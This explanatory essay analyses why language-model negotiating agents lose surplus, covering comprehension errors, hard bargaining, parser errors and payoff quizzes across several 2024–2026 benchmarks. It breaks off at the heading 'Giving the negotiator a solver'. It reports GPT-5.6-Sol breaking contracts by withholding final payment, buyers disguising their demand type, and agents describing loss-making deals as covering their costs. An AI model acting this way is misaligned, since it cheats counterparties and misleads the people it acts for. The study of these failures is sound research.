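# Misunderstanding or hard bargaining: finding out why language-model negotiators lose surplus

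## Lost surplus and its possible causes

A negotiation is a search for an agreement that both sides prefer to walking away. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to negotiate for people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bought and sold goods for about seventy people, closing 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

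Agents like these usually reach a deal, but not always a good one. In the 160 bargaining tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the most successful model, a version of Claude, came close to the highest total value on offer in only 21.2% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. In the other cases, value that the two sides could have shared went to neither. The models may have misunderstood what the offers were worth to them, or they may have understood and held out for more. There are other possible explanations too, and a low score is compatible with all of them.

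### Four issues and two tables of points

A buyer and a seller of machine parts have to agree on the price, delivery speed, payment date and handover site. Each side has a private table showing how many points it gets for each option.

| Issue | Options | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | low / middle / high | 20 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Delivery | fast / medium / slow | 50 / 25 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
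| Payment | late / middle / early | 20 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 25 / 50 |
| Site | North / South | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

If the talks fail, each side gets 30 points. That is its no-deal payoff (textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), and a rational party accepts nothing worth less. The surplus of a deal is the value it creates for the parties beyond those payoffs. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that adapts exercises from business-school courses, write $u_i(\omega)$ for what party $i$ gets from deal $\omega$ and $b_i$ for its no-deal payoff, so that the total surplus is

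$$P(\omega) = (u_1(\omega) - b_1) + (u_2(\omega) - b_2).$$

If the two sides agree on the middle price, fast delivery, early payment and the North site, the buyer gets 10 + 50 + 0 + 10 = 70 points and the seller gets 10 + 0 + 50 + 10 = 70. Their total is 140, a surplus of 80 over the 60 they would have without a deal. No package gives a higher total. Between them, the two sides get 20 points from any price, 50 from fast delivery (35 if medium, 20 if slow), 50 from early payment (35 if middle, 20 if late), and 20 from the North site (0 from South). The best choices therefore add up to 20 + 50 + 50 + 20 = 140.

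On price, every point one side gains is a point the other loses. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two hungry people dividing a pizza. The site is a compatible issue because both sides want North, just as two people who both love cheese agree on how much to put on the pizza. Delivery and payment are tradeable issues. The sides disagree about both, but fast delivery gives the buyer 50 points and takes 20 from the seller, while early payment gives the seller 50 and takes 20 from the buyer. If the buyer gets fast delivery and the seller gets early payment, each ends up 30 points better off than if it had instead won the issue it cares about less.

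The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. Seven of the 54 possible packages here are on it. Three of those total 140 points: the middle-price deal, the same deal at the low price (80 for the buyer, 60 for the seller) and the same deal at the high price (60 and 80). The other four total less. For example, a deal with a low price, fast delivery, the middle payment date and North gives the buyer 90 and the seller 35, for a total of 125, but any change that helps the seller hurts the buyer. Two common measures therefore give different results for this deal, because it is on the frontier but its surplus is 15 points below the maximum.

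### One result, two explanations

Suppose the seller's last offer is the package worth 70 to each side. The buyer has read the delivery row in reverse and thinks that fast delivery earns 0 and slow delivery earns 50, so it values the package at 10 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 20. Because it gets 30 without a deal, it refuses, which would be right if the package were worth only 20 to it. Both sides end with 30, and together they lose 80 points.

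Now suppose the buyer reads its table correctly. It values the package at 70 but refuses it because it insists on the low price, which would give it 80 and the seller 60. The seller insists on the high price, which would give it 80 and the buyer 60. Neither moves before time runs out, so each ends with 30, and together they lose 80 points.

The misreading is a comprehension error, which is a mistake a negotiator makes about its own payoffs or the rules by misreading, miscalculating or forgetting. The stand-off comes from a hard-line strategy, in which a negotiator knows what an acceptable deal is worth but refuses it to get a better one.

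Holding out can be reasonable. If the buyer thinks the seller will give way with probability $p$, insisting brings it $80p + 30(1-p)$ points on average. That beats a certain 70 only when $p$ is above 0.8, because the buyer is risking 40 points to gain 10. This is a very bad bet against an equally stubborn seller, but the buyer can't tell from its own payoff table how stubborn the seller is. A buyer that overestimates $p$ has misjudged the seller, not misunderstood its own payoffs.

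Even flawless bargainers would lose some surplus. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for the sale of a single good. If buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a profitable trade exists, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can capture every possible gain, because each side profits from misstating its value. In the standard example, the two valuations are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best achievable rules, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than a quarter. They collect 84% of the possible gains and lose the other 16% without making any calculation errors. A benchmark of 100% for a competent pair is therefore too strict when valuations are private and a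 profitable deal is uncertain.

### Losses without a misreading or a stand-off

Many inefficient negotiations still end in agreement. Suppose the two sides agree on the middle price, fast delivery and early payment but never discuss the site, so the contract defaults to South. Each gets 60, and 20 points are lost. If the agents lost track of the row for the site, this is again a comprehension error. But two agents who remember the row may each assume that the other wants South, much as human negotiators often assume a conflict where their interests coincide.

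Or suppose they settle on North and choose the middle option for the other three issues, price, delivery and payment date. Each gets 55, and 30 points are lost. Neither side misread anything or held out; if anything, both were too accommodating.

Agents may lose surplus because they misjudge the other side's priorities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) attributed the loss to this in *Mind or Message?*, where they gave agents five-issue tables much like the ones above, with a no-deal payoff at 30% of each side's maximum. Agents may also understand the other side's priorities but not use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found agents that knew what their partner wanted but did not reliably ask for something valuable in return when they conceded it.

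Surplus can also be lost through an interaction failure, where each agent understands its payoffs and neither is holding out, but the exchange between them goes wrong. For example, the buyer offers early payment in return for fast delivery and the seller agrees, but three messages later the seller's draft has medium delivery in it again. The clearest descriptions of such failures come from outside bargaining. *CooperBench* (2026) set coding agents to work together and found that they failed to pass on key information, broke their promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. Those agents were supposed to cooperate, so greed is not an obvious explanation.

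Surplus may also be lost because negotiators judge fairness in their own favour, which is easy to mistake for hard bargaining. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed evidence that people have this bias, that it causes negotiations to break down, and that correcting it reduces breakdowns. A buyer who sincerely believes that only the low price is fair behaves exactly like a buyer who is bluffing for ten more points. Both would answer questions about the point table correctly, so those questions would not reveal the bias.

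### What an evaluator would see

Researchers have several tools for telling these causes apart. A comprehension check asks the model questions with known answers about its payoffs and the rules. In a solo baseline, one model sees both payoff tables and picks a deal alone. A scripted counterpart is a programmed opponent whose hidden preferences and behaviour the evaluator knows. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as private thinking before it acts. Erdogan and colleagues also compare the result with the best offer anyone made. These tools would give roughly the following results in the four cases.

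| Instrument | Delivery row misread | Both insist on price | Site forgotten | Everything split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost in the result | 80 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Best offer made, as a share of the possible surplus | 100% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Check: buyer's value for the package worth 70 | 20 | 70 | 60 or 70 | 70 |
| Solo baseline, joint points | 110 | 140 | 120 or 140 | 140 |
| Scripted seller offers that package with slow delivery | buyer accepts | buyer refuses | buyer refuses | buyer refuses |
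| Reasoning trace | fast delivery counted as 0 | "70 is fine, press for 80" | no word about the site | halfway offers, rows never compared |

The forgotten site has two possible answers because a question that mentions North may remind the model of the row it had forgotten. The solo figure is 110 because a model that has the buyer's delivery row reversed would choose slow delivery, believing that it suits both sides. The trace helps only to the extent that the written reasoning drove the decision.

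The case with the scripted seller is the most revealing of these. The package with slow delivery is worth 20 to the buyer, but the buyer with the inverted row misreads its value as 70 and signs. It ends 10 points below its no-deal payoff, while the seller collects 90. The same mistake can produce either a breakdown or a harmful contract, depending on what the other side offers. Sorting losses by the kind of outcome, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does for supply contracts, would put these two results in different categories.

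Comparing the best offer with the result shows whether a good deal was never proposed or was proposed but not closed. Erdogan and colleagues applied this comparison to ten models, several of them current in late 2026. In one of their markets, three buyers and three sellers simultaneously submit one price each, which they cannot revise, and a rule pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks. Markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew how the other participants ranked but not their exact values, and 64.1% when they saw every value. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The pairings could have delivered more than 99% in each case, but under full information sellers asked for more above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all models but one.

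This looks like hard bargaining. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem cannot explain the lost surplus, because the agents could see everyone's values. The evidence for hard bargaining is how the prices moved. The gap between the best offer and the result would not be enough, because it is just as wide when a buyer misreads the best offer as when it knowingly rejects it.

In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no trade when bargaining over a single price, even though its own valuation was always in the prompt. It did this in 8.9% of negotiations where it knew only its own valuation, 5.6% where it also knew whether a profitable price existed, and none where it saw the other side's valuation as well. Hard bargaining does not explain this behavior. The model may have got a simple comparison wrong, or it may have put reaching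 a deal ahead of making a profit, but the attempts alone are not enough to tell which.

When two language models face each other there is a further problem, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, make the starting point of their design: the result mixes the competence of one with the quirks of the other. (In the stand-off over price, who is to blame?) They replace the opponent with a program and let the agent bargain over a price at three levels of knowledge. First it has only the opponent's offers and messages to go on. Then it receives the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits, such as its price limit and its urgency. Finally it learns the traits themselves. With $\bar U$ for average payoff and $\pi^*$ for the best policy that the evaluator can compute, the shortfall breaks up as

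$$\bar U(\pi^*) - \bar U(\pi^{\text{base}}) = \Delta_{\text{inf}} + \Delta_{\text{unc}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}},$$

where the terms stand for poor inference about the opponent, uncertainty that no inference could remove, and failure to act well on full information.

This cleanly measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its opponent, but it does not separate misunderstanding from hard bargaining. A buyer that reads its own delivery row backwards will still do so after learning all the seller's private information, so its loss is counted in $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. So is the loss of a buyer that keeps demanding the low price after learning that the seller will never grant it.

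### What a calculator can and cannot fix

A tool that looks up any package in the table and returns its value would correct the buyer's misreading. The tool would return 70, and the buyer would compare 70 with 30 and accept. The tool has to read the table itself, because a calculator given the inverted row would return 20 again. In the stand-off, both sides already know that the package is worth 70, so the tool would change nothing. Resolving the stand-off would require changing the instructions or the incentives, or bringing in a mediator.

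*Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a paper on human negotiation, also ties the remedy to the type of breakdown. It recommends changing the structure of the talks when both parties want the breakdown, persuasion when one party forces it, and correcting the parties' biases when neither wants it. This scheme is hard to apply here because it classifies breakdowns by what the parties want at the end. The buyer with the inverted row does want to break off, since it prefers 30 to a supposed 20, but persuasion would work only if it included rechecking the table.

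In the results of Zhu and colleagues, a model with poor arithmetic still reached respectable deals. GPT-4.1 got its calculations right 5.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 100% of the time. In a separate exercise, where each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, GPT-4.1 secured 80.5% of the available surplus and GPT-5.2 secured 92.4%. Both models are old by December 2026. Calculation scores jumped between generations, from 15.3% for Grok 3 to 93.5% for Grok 4, which suggests that plain miscalculation explains less and less of what the leading models lose.

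An experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes close to testing the calculator. The model Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, one of whom, the proposer, chose a single plan for all three to vote on. If anyone voted no, everyone got a fallback payoff. In one game the fallback paid 41, 42 and 42. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer chose one that paid 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted no. The ballots alone would show who blocked the deal, but not that the blocker had asked for a plan that paid everyone more than the fallback.

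Ali then ran 60 games with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw the same payoffs and the same reminder that the plan needed three yes votes, but one also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. That copy reached agreements that benefited everyone in 31 games, compared with 6 for the other, so providing the count removed nearly half of the failures. In the other 29 games, the aided proposer put forward a plan marked as good for two of the three groups and lost the vote. That could be stubbornness or a failure to connect the count with the vote. Picking at random from the four plans would have produced a mutually beneficial proposal half the time, so even the aided proposer did about as well as chance. Ali points out that the 31 successes are also ambiguous, because a proposer could succeed by picking any plan marked with a three, without working out how anyone would vote.

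## Supply-chain contracts: sorting losses by the kind of outcome

A simple way to look for causes is to sort negotiations by whether they ended without a deal, with a deal that left somebody worse off than no deal, or with a deal on poor terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does this for supply contracts. It covers 9,840 negotiations, and the breakdown below comes from 2,160 of them, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself.

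### The game and its benchmark

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate two numbers, the quantity $q$ and the total payment $T$. The buyer knows whether demand $D$ averages 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in either case. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Their expected profits are

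$$\pi_B = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T, \qquad \pi_S = T - 30q.$$

$T$ cancels out when you add the two profits, so the surplus depends only on the quantity. It is largest when the buyer orders exactly the average demand, reaching about $2,161 if that average is 80 units and $961 if it is 40. Haggling over the payment moves money between the two sides and can reduce the surplus only if they fail to reach a deal.

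The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs as offers come in. Such bargainers would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. A buyer who moves first reveals its demand through its order and gets a deal at once. A seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer in round two. The two sides together capture nearly all of the surplus. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not account for the models' losses here, because both sides know from the start that a profitable deal exists.

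The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. Profits shrank with every round of delay, and their prompts included this rule. With that shrinkage included, they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. Some of the delay may have been deliberate. The breakdown excludes losses from delay and covers only the 4.56 percentage points of surplus lost for other reasons.

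| Models | No deal | Deal worse than none for one side | Poor terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.11 | 0.56 | 2.89 | 4.56 |
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |

The figures for failed talks overall and for the flagship models' poor terms are both 1.11 by coincidence. All nine models are old by December 2026, and the baseline models were already a generation behind the others.

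The table measures lost surplus, not the number of mishaps. A failed negotiation loses all the available surplus, so the 1.11 points are 24 failures out of 2,160 negotiations, and baseline models account for 23 of them. Loss-making deals were nearly six times as common, at 138, but accounted for half as much lost surplus because each still created, on average, about 91% of what was available.

In one example, a buyer with low demand proposed to pay $2,400 for 40 units. Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it stood to lose $239.37 while the seller made $1,200. But 40 was the quantity that maximized joint surplus, so an evaluator who looked only at joint surplus would give the deal a perfect efficiency score and miss the buyer's mistake.

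### What a loss-making deal says about cause

A party that ends up below its no-deal payoff could have done better by walking away, so it has not bargained hard and won, though its opponent may have bargained very hard. This inference is unusually clear in this game because the prompts told both sides to reject loss-making contracts, there was no later business to win, and each side had all the information it needed to calculate its own expected profit.

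That leaves error or over-compliance, where the model signed because it put reaching an agreement ahead of its own profit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists three possibilities: the model miscalculated its profit, failed to check the result against zero, or ignored the instruction to refuse.

Miscalculation fits the pattern best. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of agreements and sellers in 1.4%. The losses were also concentrated in two models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its agreements) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Neither is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model among the baseline models, had a rate of 2.9%. But the two worst models are also the oldest, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

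The private notes also suggest misunderstanding. The buyer who proposed $2,400 wrote that this left it a small profit margin, but even if it had sold all 40 units at $60, it would only have broken even. A seller proposed 45 units for $900 and said that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. If these models were knowingly taking a loss to reach agreement, it's odd that they described the deals as covering their costs. Still, what a model writes doesn't prove why it acted.

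### Failed talks and poor terms

Failed talks are harder to interpret. As with the machine parts, either a misreading or a stand-off could explain the failure, and agents may also run out of rounds while each misinterprets what the other has agreed to. Failures are concentrated among baseline models, which suggests incompetence, but a weak model can also misjudge how long to hold out.

In one variation on the experiment, the researchers deleted everything in the prompts about the cost of delay. The models then bargained for 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, but they still reached agreement about 98% of the time. This is weak evidence against deliberate holding out as the cause of the breakdowns.

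In the other variation, the agents exchanged numerical offers without messages. Agreement among baseline models fell from 96.8% to 90.6%, while flagship models still agreed every time. The payoffs were the same, so the agents had no new financial reason to refuse. Some of the additional breakdowns were probably interaction failures between agents that needed messages to reach a deal, although the messages may also have helped weak models with their arithmetic.

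In this game, the terms can be poor only if the quantity is wrong. High-demand buyers caused most of the resulting loss. They ordered 74.3 units on average instead of 80, and 39% of them ordered at least 5% too little. The loss rises quickly with the size of the mistake. An order of 74 units loses about 2% of the surplus, and an order of 64 loses about 12%.

A seller who learns that demand is high will ask for more money, so a high-demand buyer may have a strategic reason to order too little and pose as a low-demand buyer. A language model that classified the buyers' turns labeled 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns as posing as the other type, compared with 1.3% of low-demand buyers' turns.

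But losses were larger where buyers disguised their type less often. Flagship buyers posed as the other type more often than baseline buyers (11.1% of turns against 4.5%), yet with high demand they ordered much closer to the optimum (77.7 units against 70.5). High-demand buyers also both posed least and ordered least when the prompt made delay most expensive for them. Deliberate disguise therefore can't explain most of the shortfall.

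Bad arithmetic and caution about unsold stock might each explain some of the shortfall. The agents may also have haggled over quantity as if it were a second price. High-demand buyers who made the opening offer asked for 77.8 units and ended up with 74.3, so most of their shortfall arose during the talks. More reasoning effort did not clearly help GPT-5.2, which captured 97.2%, 98.2% and 97.7% of the surplus at low, medium and high effort. These differences could easily be chance.

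The kind of outcome also doesn't show which model was responsible for the loss. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus when it bargained with itself but 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Nearly all the loss in the pairing with GPT-5.2 came from poor terms.

### Harder sums or thinner margins?

If miscalculation causes losses, harder calculations should cause more of them. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, ran an experiment that appears to test this. A customer with $200 wants pizza, pasta and soup in each of five production weeks, and a caterer makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The two have up to 50 rounds to write a contract in ordinary language that sets prices, quantities and payment dates. If they fail to agree, neither gains or loses anything.

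Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol played in all nine pairings, and each pairing negotiated three times in each of six environments. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. Of those contracts, 135 (84.9%) were mutually beneficial, and the other 24 left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal.

In the easiest environment, ingredient prices are fixed and every order arrives in full. All nine pairings averaged a mutually beneficial result there, and some reached the Pareto frontier. In Sajja and colleagues' environment 5, prices jump from week to week, stock spoils, and anything from half to all of an order arrives, although the caterer pays for the full order. Only three pairings averaged a mutually beneficial result there.

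The randomness in Environment 5 makes the food more expensive as well as the sums harder. The customer's valuations and the caterer's starting cash of $20 are the same in both environments. A pizza takes one unit of each ingredient, and together these cost $4 at the fixed prices. In Environment 5 they cost $6 on average, and because about a quarter of each order goes missing, the real cost is about $8. The customer values a pizza at $12, so the surplus on it falls from $8 to about $4. Soup is worth $3 to the customer and now costs about $3.33 to make, but the customer must have at least one a week.

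For the weekly minimum of one of each dish, the surplus shrinks from $13 to about $5, before counting spoilage or the spare stock that reliable delivery requires. Suppose the agents agree on a price that is $6 a week away from the one that would split the surplus evenly. Both sides still gain if the surplus is $13, but one of them loses $3.50 if it is $5. The proportion of bad contracts can therefore rise even if the models make the same mistakes.

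A third environment, which serves as a partial control, has the same randomness as Environment 5, but the customer values the dishes more highly ($20, $10 and $5) and the caterer starts with $40. Seven of the nine pairings averaged a mutually beneficial result. Because the randomness is the same, harder calculation alone cannot explain the drop to three in Environment 5, and thin margins or a shortage of cash must have contributed. Randomness still seems to have had some effect of its own, because all nine pairings succeeded with these valuations when there was little or no randomness.

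The incentives and the information changed too. Only the caterer knows how prices, deliveries and spoilage vary. A customer can therefore sign a bad contract, such as one that makes it pay for dishes that may never come, without misunderstanding the facts it has. A deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal is good evidence of error only if that party had the information to value the deal.

Sajja and colleagues' scoring adds another complication because it assumes that each side will honour a contract for as long as the other does. In a separate test, the same models carried out ready-made contracts with a partner that kept its word. As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. An agent that planned to do this would value a contract above its official score. There is no evidence that the negotiators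 planned this, but a bad score doesn't rule it out.

A simple program shows that rough calculations can be enough to find good deals. Each side starts with an ambitious demand and lowers it towards its no-deal payoff as the deadline approaches. The customer assumes that all the food will arrive, the caterer uses average prices and ignores spoilage, and neither reveals its private information. The program still found mutually beneficial contracts in Environment 5. A comparison with the models favours the program, because its results are the best contracts from many runs with different settings, while the result for each pair of models is an average of three runs.

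Misjudged value still looks like a better explanation than hard bargaining for most of the bad contracts, because 98% of the talks ended in agreement. Caterers, who have the harder planning problem, also made more unworkable proposals. Depending on the model, 69.0% to 88.7% of their proposals were feasible, against 96.5% to 99.3% of customers'. Telling the agents to accept only contracts they expected to gain from had no significant effect, as you would expect if they already believed they were gaining. Of the instructions added to the negotiation prompts, only advice to include contingency clauses had a significant effect. To find out how much the harder calculations matter, researchers would have to add the randomness and cut ingredient prices enough to keep the surplus the same.

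### Failures that never happened

Some recorded losses are errors by the software that reads the transcripts. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had copies of llama-3.1-8b-instant, a small and now very old model, divide two goods in free conversation. One agent valued good A more, and the other valued good B more. A parsing program then searched the text for the word ACCEPT on its own line and for a split in a specific format.

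The parser recorded three failures in 30 negotiations, and the researchers read all three transcripts. Two were real agreements that the parser had missed. In one, an agent confirmed the allocation without writing ACCEPT, and in the other, ACCEPT was on the same line as the split. In the third transcript, an agent confusingly made a counter-offer and accepted it in the same message, though the parser also couldn't read its "62/38 split". The true success rate was therefore about 29 in 30, or 97%, instead of the recorded 90%. An earlier parser with more bugs had recorded 70%.

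A missed agreement counts as zero, which lowers the average a lot. The 27 deals that the parser recognised captured 75.3% of the possible value, but including three zeros lowers the figure to 67.8%. If the two missed deals were about as good as the rest, the correct average would be 72.8%. Two badly formatted acceptances would then account for five percentage points of the loss, which is more than the entire gap in the supply-chain experiment. Most of the remaining loss looks like compromise, since splitting both goods evenly would capture 75%.

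The 24 breakdowns in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* appear to be real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread them and 276 other negotiations, and agreed with the original software every time about whether there was a deal. The researchers also found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit instead of the total payment. If read literally, an order for 40 units at $40 each would have the seller giving up $1,200 worth of goods for $40. The researchers converted the four prices to totals before scoring.

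## Payoff quizzes and a solver: can the model read and add up its own payoffs?

The loss-making supply contracts are only indirect evidence of miscalculation. A more direct test is to ask the model what a deal is worth to it and check the answer. Another is to do the calculations for the model and see whether its deals improve.

### Questions about a campsite

In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built 35 tasks from four collections of human negotiations. In one collection, two neighbours at a campsite divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. In the other three, people divide books, hats and balls; trade artifacts such as a painting and a lamp; or settle the terms of a job. For the comprehension questions, the model read the instructions, and sometimes the dialogue, from one person's side and answered as that person, without negotiating.

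Suppose a package of food is worth 3 points to you, water 5 and firewood 4, and you end up with one package of food, two of water and two of firewood. The table gives the right answers to four of the questions and GPT-4's accuracy on them. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so it is very old by December 2026.

| Question | Right answer in the example | GPT-4, campsite | GPT-4, books, hats and balls |
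|---|---|---|---|
| What is one item of each kind worth to you? | 3, 5 and 4 | 100% | 100% |
| What is the most you could get in any deal? | 36 | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| How many items of each kind did you get? | 1, 2 and 2 | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| How many points did you get? | 3 + 10 + 8 = 21 | 8.3% | 66.4% |

GPT-4 averaged 81% on questions that required only the instructions, although a simple program could answer all of them perfectly. On questions about the final deal, the last two rows of the table, it averaged 65.3%. It always read its payoffs correctly and nearly always worked out who got what, but it often failed to multiply and add. On campsite totals it scored below the 14.2% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

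The format of the questions explains much of this. The prompts for the two arithmetic questions required only a single number, so GPT-4 had to do three multiplications and two additions without writing anything down. When Kwon and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, GPT-4's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the arithmetic tasks they tested. A quiz is therefore informative about a negotiator only if it allows as much written reasoning as the negotiation does.

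The 33.3% in the second row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The campsite values are always 3, 4 and 5 in some order, so the maximum is always 36 and there are only six possible payoff lists. The models scored 0%, 33.3% and 50% on this question. These are all multiples of one sixth, as you would expect from six prompts, so GPT-4 may have got just two prompts right. The books, hats and balls have many more possible payoff lists, so the 33.7% is more reliable.

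Newer models do much better at this kind of arithmetic, as Zhu and colleagues' calculation scores showed.

### Rules, past moves and running totals

Researchers who study repeated games have a similar problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, almost any sequence of choices could be a deliberate strategy, so the choices alone don't show whether a model has understood the game.

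Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, dealt with this by writing a quiz with three groups of questions:

- **Rules:** What is the lowest payoff in a single round? What does a player get from a particular pair of choices?
- **Time:** Which round is it now? What did a player choose in round 5, and how many points did that earn?
- **State:** How often has a player cooperated so far? What is that player's total?

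Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered these questions in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that chose at random. Most accuracies were between 80% and 100%.

Those scores come from a prompt that the researchers had revised until Llama 2 did well on the quiz. An earlier version gave the history of the game but no running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself, and it did badly on the questions about the game's state. When the researchers put the totals in the prompt, its accuracy became almost perfect. The change was sensible for a study of cooperation because it made bad addition a less likely explanation for the models' choices. But Llama 2 could now copy the totals instead of calculating them, so the revised quiz doesn't show whether it could add up its own payoffs in a negotiation.

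In the same experiments, Llama 2 behaved in a way that looks strategic but probably isn't. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the full history, it then drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. Cooperating with such an opponent only loses points, though an observer might call it forgiveness. When the prompt contained just the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting to the end. The opponent and payoffs were the same, so the length of the history made the difference. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leans towards positive-sounding options and has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts. The length of the history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

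A late concession in a long negotiation could have the same cause. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a shortened transcript and seeing whether it still concedes.

In September 2026, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (*Indirect tipping*) used the same quiz to screen four small open models for a game in which two players each pick a word. Both players gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The researchers created 100 agents per model, gave each a random memory of at most three rounds, and asked each agent every question.

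Llama-3.2-3B always identified the lowest and highest payoffs correctly. But it gave the right payoff for a particular pair of choices only 82% of the time, and correctly counted how often a player had chosen a word only 68% of the time. On the counting question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76%, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 93% and Phi-4 97%. Many of the wrong answers came from counting the wrong player's choices or adding both players' choices together. A negotiator that made this mistake might mistake the other side's concession for its own.

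Llama averaged 90% over all nine questions, but a negotiator has to value one offer after another. If a model was right 82% of the time and its errors were independent, it would value five offers in a row correctly only 37% of the time ($0.82^5 \approx 0.37$). These are very small models playing a simple coordination game, so their scores are not estimates for leading models in a negotiation. But they show why researchers should report the results for each question.

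### Notes written during the talks

A quiz can also be part of the negotiation. Davidson and colleagues had each agent write a private note before every message, listing the offers it would accept on each issue. They compared the note with the offer in the message. If an agent noted that it would accept no fewer than five slices of pizza and then proposed to take four, they counted the offer as inconsistent.

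When GPT-4 negotiated with itself, 91% of its offers were consistent with its notes, but only 28% of its games ended in agreement. Claude 2 was less consistent (79%) but reached agreement more often (61%). Both models are very old by December 2026, and GPT-4 played only about 15 games of each type because it was expensive to run.

An agent can follow its notes consistently and still do badly, because the notes may rest on a misreading of its payoffs. The machine-parts buyer that has read its delivery row in reverse notes that it wants slow delivery and asks for it, so it is consistent. The buyer that insists on the low price is also consistent, because it notes that price and asks for it. The measure penalises an agent only for offering something worse for itself than its note allows, so a comprehension error and a hard-line strategy can both get full marks.

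Comparing the notes with the payoff table would catch only some misreadings. In these games an agent got nothing if the talks failed, so any deal with a positive payoff was better than none. An agent that wrote "at least five slices" was therefore stating a bargaining position, which can't be marked right or wrong. A question such as "how many points are five slices worth to you?" would have a correct answer.

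GPT-4 reached agreement in 75% of games about one issue on which the two sides had opposed interests, but in only 5% of games with two such issues that the sides weighted differently. The second type of game requires more calculation, but it also gives the agents more to disagree about, so the drop could reflect either misunderstanding or hard bargaining.

The games with a single compatible issue are more revealing because both sides wanted the same outcome. When GPT-4 reached agreement in these games, it got 99% of the possible payoff, which would be hard to do if it had badly misread its payoff table. Yet 42% of the games ended without an agreement. The agents may have failed to discover that their interests coincided, which is an interaction failure. The scoring may also have contributed, because Davidson and colleagues counted an agreement only if the two agents' private notes matched.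 The 9% of offers counted as inconsistent may include scoring errors too, since GPT-3.5 extracted the offers from the messages.

Missing information about the rules caused some failures in early trials. When the prompt did not show the number of rounds left, two GPT-4 agents would get close to a deal, with one offering $900 in rent and the other asking for $1,000, and then move towards the middle ($925 and eventually $942) without reaching an agreement. This is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know when the talks will end. Showing the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50%. The 28% comes from games that already showed it.

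### Giving the negotiator a solver

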